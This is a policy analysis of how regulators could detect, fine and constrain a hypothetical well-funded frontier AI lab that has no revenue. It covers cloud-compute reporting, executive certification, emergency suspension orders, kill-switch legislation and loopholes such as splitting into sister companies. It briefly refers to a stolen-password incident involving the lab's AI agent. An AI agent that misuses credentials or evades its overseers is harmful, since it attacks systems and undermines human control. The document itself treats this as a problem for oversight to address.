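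An investor with significant influence over a private company, which accountants normally presume at 20% of the votes, may have to publish the company's financial statements if the stake is also large compared with the investor's own finances. The usual threshold is 20% of the investor's assets or income. For Nvidia, 20% of assets would be $64 billion, twice SSI's last known valuation, while an investor with $20 billion in assets would pass the threshold with a $5 billion stake. The richest backers can therefore invest the most in a lab without having to publish its financial statements.

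The same filing shows that a supplier identifies its customer when the sum is big enough. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with data center leases for OpenAI. Nvidia named OpenAI and the site in Pike County, Ohio, and disclosed the planned computing load of about 4.25 gigawatts and the 20-year lease term.

Nvidia's filing discloses even less about its sales than about its investments. Nvidia reports that one direct customer accounted for 16% of the quarter's revenue, but doesn't name it. Accounting rules require Nvidia to report such percentages only for customers that provide at least 10% of its revenue, or about $9.6 billion that quarter. If the example lab spent its entire computing budget on Nvidia chips, it would account for about 0.5% of Nvidia's revenue.

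Suppliers sometimes announce their customers because it is good publicity. In April 2025, Alphabet's cloud business said it would sell SSI access to its AI chips. That same week, a source told Reuters that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in SSI, but all three companies declined to comment (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, 2025). Nvidia said another private lab, Thinking Machines Lab, plans to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, but described its own investment in the lab only as "significant".

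Congress could require listed companies to name every frontier lab in which they hold more than, say, $100 million, even if the stake is too small to matter to their shareholders. In 2010 it similarly required listed companies to report on their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighboring countries, mainly to reduce the money reaching armed groups. A federal appeals court later struck down part of that rule because it forced companies to describe their products as not found to be "conflict free". A duty to state the size of a stake should be easier to defend because it involves no moral judgment. But the duty would reveal nothing about the example lab if none of its investors were listed.

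Mutual funds already disclose more. They have to publish lists of their holdings, including shares in private companies, with an estimated value for each. If one of the example lab's 25 funds were a mutual fund, anyone could follow that fund's estimate of the lab's value.

### The example lab's footprint

If the lab rents its 100,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each, it spends about $1.75 billion, most of its computing budget. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster needs about 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

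| Who | What they know about the lab | What the public can learn from them today |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | chips rented, payments, when the chips are busy | nothing, unless it announces the contract |
| Maker of the chips | total sold to the cloud company, perhaps the intended user | sales figures that don't identify the lab |
| Electricity company | about 150 megawatts of demand at the site | perhaps the site's demand, under the landlord's name |
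| Each of the 25 funds | what it paid, the accounts it negotiated for, what the lab showed it | usually nothing; holdings and values if it is a mutual fund |
| A listed investor, if there were one | the same as a fund, and perhaps more technical detail | a total for all its private investments |

If the lab filed a Form D, it would add the amount raised and the directors' names. The public would not learn from any of these sources that the lab had trained a frontier model.

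Cloud companies are the best place to start, since they could use existing bills to report each customer's name and how much computing it rented. The reporting threshold should be based on the chips' top speed and the hours rented, so nobody has to measure how much of that capacity the customer used. A threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days would apply to customers renting about 13,000 of these chips, at a cost of about $56 million. The example lab would have to split its rental among eight providers to stay under the threshold at each. Even if the lab switched to the training method that needs only a quarter of the operations, its 23-day rental would still be almost twice the threshold.

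### Where these reports fall short

**Labs that own their data centers.** A lab that buys its own chips has no outside cloud company to report on it. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal, but then the lab would keep records on itself. The seller could report the delivery instead. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3×10^27 operations in a year, enough for a dozen training runs of 10^26. A delivery record would show this capacity, but not how the lab used it. Nvidia also sells many chips through distributors and server makers, so whoever delivers the finished machines to the data center should have to report.

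**Foreign providers.** As written, the 2024 proposal did not apply to cloud companies outside the United States, according to JD Supra. If the example lab moved its training to one of them, an American regulator might receive no report. The law should also require the lab to list every provider it uses, wherever it is. Investors' records or the lab's payments could reveal a provider the lab left out.

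Cloud companies promise to keep customers' information confidential, and the federal Stored Communications Act generally stops them from volunteering customer records to the government, so a statute would have to authorise the reports. It should limit them to names, locations and amounts of computing, because detailed data on how a customer's chips behave could reveal its methods. Some cloud companies also compete with their customers. Alphabet builds its own models, sells computing to SSI and reportedly owns part of it, so it has reasons both to protect SSI and to learn from it. Staff who prepare a cloud company's reports should not share them with its AI researchers or investment team.

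**Safety.** A supplier's report can tell a regulator which lab to question and roughly how large its model is. The regulator would still need the lab's logs, or someone who had seen them, to learn what the model did on August 20, the day of the stolen-password incident. The cloud company's bill for that day would look the same as the bill for the day before. The company's network records might show something unusual if the agent had attacked another company, but probably not if everything happened inside the lab's own systems.

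## Enforcing the duties against a lab with no revenue

Once a supplier or an employee leads a regulator to a lab that ignores the rules, the regulator needs a way to make the lab comply. Most AI statutes rely on fines, which lawmakers usually design for companies with sales. The example lab has $10 billion from investors but no sales, so some fines don't apply to it and it can easily pay the rest.

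### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only from large frontier developers. If the example lab hid an incident it had to report, it would face no penalty under the Act. The Attorney General might instead use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows court orders against unlawful business practices and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The lab would argue that the legislature deliberately spared smaller developers.

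New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only against large developers.

The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The example lab has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or roughly $17 million, if the AI Act covered it at all. Without that fixed sum, the maximum would be zero. It would also be zero under the rule for most other violations of the Act, which caps a small or medium-sized company's fine at the lower of the two amounts. EU law generally treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover, and the example lab qualifies despite its $32 billion valuation. The rule on fines for model providers has no such discount,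 and a drafter who copies the EU system should leave it out too.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is tougher. Its penalty of up to $1 million applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. If thieves copied the example lab's weights and the lab hid the theft for a year after the report was due, the lab could owe up to $365 million. The June draft that preceded the bill had a similar daily penalty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

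The example lab spends about $5.5 million a day on computing, which gives a sense of how small most of these sums are.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Does it apply to the example lab? | Share of the $10 billion raised | Equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | no | 0.01% | about 4 hours |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | no | 0.03% | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | about $17 million | only if the lab is a provider | 0.17% | 3 days |
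| FRONTIER Act, report 30 days late | $30 million | yes, if enacted | 0.3% | 5.5 days |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days of defying an emergency order | $300 million | yes, if enacted | 3% | 55 days |

Only the last penalty costs more per day than the lab spends on computing.

### Fines based on spending

A simple fix is to cap the fine at the highest of three figures: 3% of revenue, 3% of yearly spending on AI development (measured as in the coverage test), or a fixed minimum. The example lab's maximum fine would then be $60 million a year, as much as it pays all its employees.

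Even that fine may be too small. If officials discover one hidden violation in five, the average cost of hiding one is $12 million, or about what the lab spends on computing in two days. A lab that believes it is racing to build superintelligence might pay that for a month without scrutiny. Raising the percentage would help, but the Constitution forbids excessive fines, and a judge might reject a billion-dollar penalty for filing a form late. A fine also comes out of the investors' money, while the executives who decided to hide the violation may lose very little.

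### Court orders and emergency orders

A court can order a lab to comply whatever its finances. Under the House bill, the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could ask a judge for such an order against a frontier developer. If the lab ignored the order, the judge could hold it in contempt, impose rising daily fines and eventually jail the people responsible. Drafters should include this power expressly and let the judge order the lab to admit inspectors.

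The bill's emergency power to suspend a dangerous model is faster. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and serves a provisional order that suspends or restricts it. The Secretary must first give the lab a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The lab has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
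3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order can replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew the final order by making a new finding each time.
4. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force unless the judge pauses it.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face 10 years in prison. For a lab whose only valuable asset is its model, losing the use of it for 90 days would be far worse than any fine in the table. But the power covers only imminent catastrophes, so it could not be used to enforce ordinary disclosure duties such as quarterly reports.

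A suspension also works only if the lab can stop its own agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain that ability (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to use it.

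### Making executives sign

Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act is willful. New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the new RAISE Act office, requires the top executive and the head of security at a bank or insurer to sign a yearly statement about cybersecurity.

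At the example lab, the chief executive and the head of safety could sign each quarterly report. The founders own shares worth billions, so the risk of prison may influence them more than the risk of a fine on the company. That risk of prison would also give the head of safety a good reason to refuse to sign a report that omitted the stolen-password incident.

An executive could try to stay ignorant. The law for listed companies partly prevents this by making the executives who sign reports confirm that they have set up a system to bring them the relevant facts and have recently checked it. An AI law should copy this requirement, but punish only knowing falsehoods. If it also punishes mistakes, sensible people will avoid the job or qualify every report until it is useless.

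### Restricting money and computing

A lab without customers depends completely on its investors and suppliers. The SEC's "bad actor" rule bars a company from selling securities privately under Rule 506 if the company, its directors or certain other people have particular convictions or court orders against them. Congress could extend the rule to serious violations of an AI reporting law, but would also have to restrict private sales under Section 4(a)(2). The example lab has enough cash to ignore such a ban for years. Real labs may want to raise money sooner, as SSI did when it raised money three times in 22 months.

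Cutting off a lab's access to computing would have an immediate effect. A regulator could publish a list of registered labs, and cloud companies would check it before renting anyone enough chips to train a frontier model. The House bill goes partway, as it would bar a large frontier developer from developing or running a frontier model without a current registration. But the specific penalty for breaking that rule is only $10,000 a day, which the example lab spends on computing in less than three minutes.

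Cutting off a lab's compute makes sense when the lab has refused to register or has defied a court for, say, 60 days, but it is too drastic for a late report. The cutoff should apply to new chips before existing ones, and the lab should keep enough capacity to guard its weights and monitor any agents still running.

### Ways to avoid the duties

To avoid these penalties, a lab may restructure so that the duties never apply, for example by splitting into several companies. Suppose the example lab's funds set up four sister companies that train the same model in turn, each adding 7.5×10^25 operations. The finished model has used 3×10^26 operations, but no single company has passed 10^26. The law should therefore count every operation used to produce a set of weights, whoever performed it.

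Splitting a lab into sister companies could also divide its spending. Rules on affiliates normally depend on control. If 25 funds each own 4% of every sister company, no fund controls any of them, so even a definition of affiliates as broad as the one in Ball's draft statute may not cover them. A drafter can add a second test that treats companies as one developer if they have mostly the same owners and share staff, weights or computing.

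Under the House bill, an emergency order would bind anyone who knew about it and worked with the developer to get around it. The order would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a lab couldn't escape the order by distilling the model into a smaller one and moving that to a new company. These provisions apply only to emergency orders, and ordinary reporting duties need them too.

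A lab can set up a foreign parent company within days, but moving its 60 employees and 150-megawatt cluster is harder. The law should therefore ignore the place of incorporation and apply if the lab trains or runs a covered model in the country, employs people there to develop one, or raises money from investors there. If the lab does move its staff and computers, the regulator loses most of its power to inspect. The regulator can still require the lab to keep a local agent who answers questions as a condition of raising money or renting computers in the country. The United States also requires licenses to export advanced chips to some countries, and could make reporting a condition of those licenses.

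A lab can also stop training just below a threshold. The example lab would have to stop its cluster on day 28, at about 9.7×10^25 operations. If the law counts every operation used to produce a model's weights, the lab couldn't avoid the threshold by resuming training from those weights later. To cover a lab that does stop for good, the law could require a short notice at a lower level, such as 3×10^25 operations or $300 million a year in spending. It could also let the regulator apply the duties to a particular lab by a written decision that the lab can appeal. The criteria for such decisions should be clear, since investors will want to know in advance which companies they could reach.

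Finally, a lab could try to avoid the duties by calling all its work research. This approach suits the example lab best because its staff do little else, and the EU's exemptions show how broad such wording can be. An American drafter may not need a research exemption, because a run of 10^26 operations costs around $140 million, which already excludes almost every university. If legislators insist on one, it could be limited to academic institutions, or to experiments on a model that hasn't yet begun to write code, produce training data or test other models for the lab's regular work. The lab should have to keep records that prove it qualifies.

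### Free-speech limits on public reports

A lab that can't avoid a disclosure rule may challenge it in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make a company speak. The outcome depends heavily on what the company must disclose and to whom.

The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The example lab offers no service and advertises nothing, so it would argue that this test doesn't apply.

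*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) would help the lab. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial. But the Court said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual disclosures about commercial products. A regulator would rely on that passage, although a model in internal use is not obviously a commercial product.

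In the 2015 conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a divided federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. went further and limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale, which would exclude nearly everything a private lab might report. The majority also objected that requiring the phrase "conflict free" made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. But the court left a good deal of factual disclosure in place, because companies still had to investigate their minerals and file reports with the SEC.

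In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this made companies express opinions on politically disputed topics. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that many AI disclosure rules are unconstitutional for the same reason, because guessing about future safety risks also means expressing a view. Perault works for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in the result because it has invested in SSI. The argument is still serious against a duty to publish predictions about whether a model might cause a catastrophe, but it is much weaker against a duty to publish the number of operations used in training, which is an undisputed fact.

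Filing a report confidentially reduces the First Amendment problem but doesn't remove it. Perault points out that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another 2024 decision, the same court applied the First Amendment to assessments of harm to children, even though companies would have given them only to the state. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), however, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the SEC demand information about an investment manager's holdings, reasoning that telling a regulator something in private is less of an imposition than telling the public.

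The example lab's report on internal use could separate facts from opinions. The public summary would cover the training operations, the tasks the agents perform, the share of their changes that people review, and the scores on fixed tests. The safety case, which is mostly opinion, would go to the regulator. If the regulator wants to warn the public, it can publish its own assessment, since the First Amendment doesn't stop the government from speaking for itself.

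The law's stated purpose also affects whether it can withstand a court challenge. California lost *X Corp.* partly because its rule demanded more than consumers needed to make informed choices. A law for labs without consumers would be very hard to defend if its stated purpose were to inform consumers. Protecting the public from stolen weights, cyberattacks and loss of control is a more accurate and stronger purpose. The law should also provide that if a court strikes down one duty, the others remain in force.

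### Preemption and the federal negotiations

Congress could still preempt a state law that survives these challenges. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that President Trump pushed for this in November 2025, calling for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state systems. A month later, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

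An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 remains in force. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which supports Jung's conclusion.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. However, the act set no end date for the preemption.

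The July text is especially bad for efforts to cover the example lab. Its ban on state duties protects any company that trains or owns a model, including a model "for internal use", no matter how few federal duties the company is subject to. A better clause would displace a state duty only for developers subject to the matching federal duty.

The ban applies to "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that obligations dating from January 2026 are no longer new. The bill would also not affect general laws that don't target AI developers, so a state could still require every very large private company to publish accounts, or every very large user of computing power to register, whatever its industry.

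In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, but a bill about products and releases might do nothing about a lab with no products or releases. Five days after the Reuters report, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment. It also wanted states to keep the right to go further.

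By December the House debate had moved towards the coalition's position. On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, with safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act.

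| Proposal | Main approach | Would it displace stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | reports, audits, emergency orders | yes, on three subjects |
| Senate draft, September | duty of care, power to block releases | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | outside verifiers, power to block dangerous models, no binding federal safety standards | no |
| MONITOR Act | government approval before a release | no |
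| SAFE AI Act | government testing before release or internal use, binding standards | no |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the last three and considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Act fits the example lab best because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal deployment. MONITOR's approval system depends on a release, so the lab could avoid it by releasing nothing. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That could cost a lab with $10 billion far more than a fine, because the damages would depend on the harm rather than the lab's sales.

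The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for the example lab to complete six training runs the length of its last one. Drafters could bring forward the simplest duties, such as registration and incident reports, since the government doesn't need testing staff to receive them.

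None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats then take control, which probably makes broad preemption less likely, though Trump could still veto a bill that leaves state laws in place.

The White House is acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The SI Force could easily leave out a lab that has released nothing, and a later president could drop the policy, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules in 2025.
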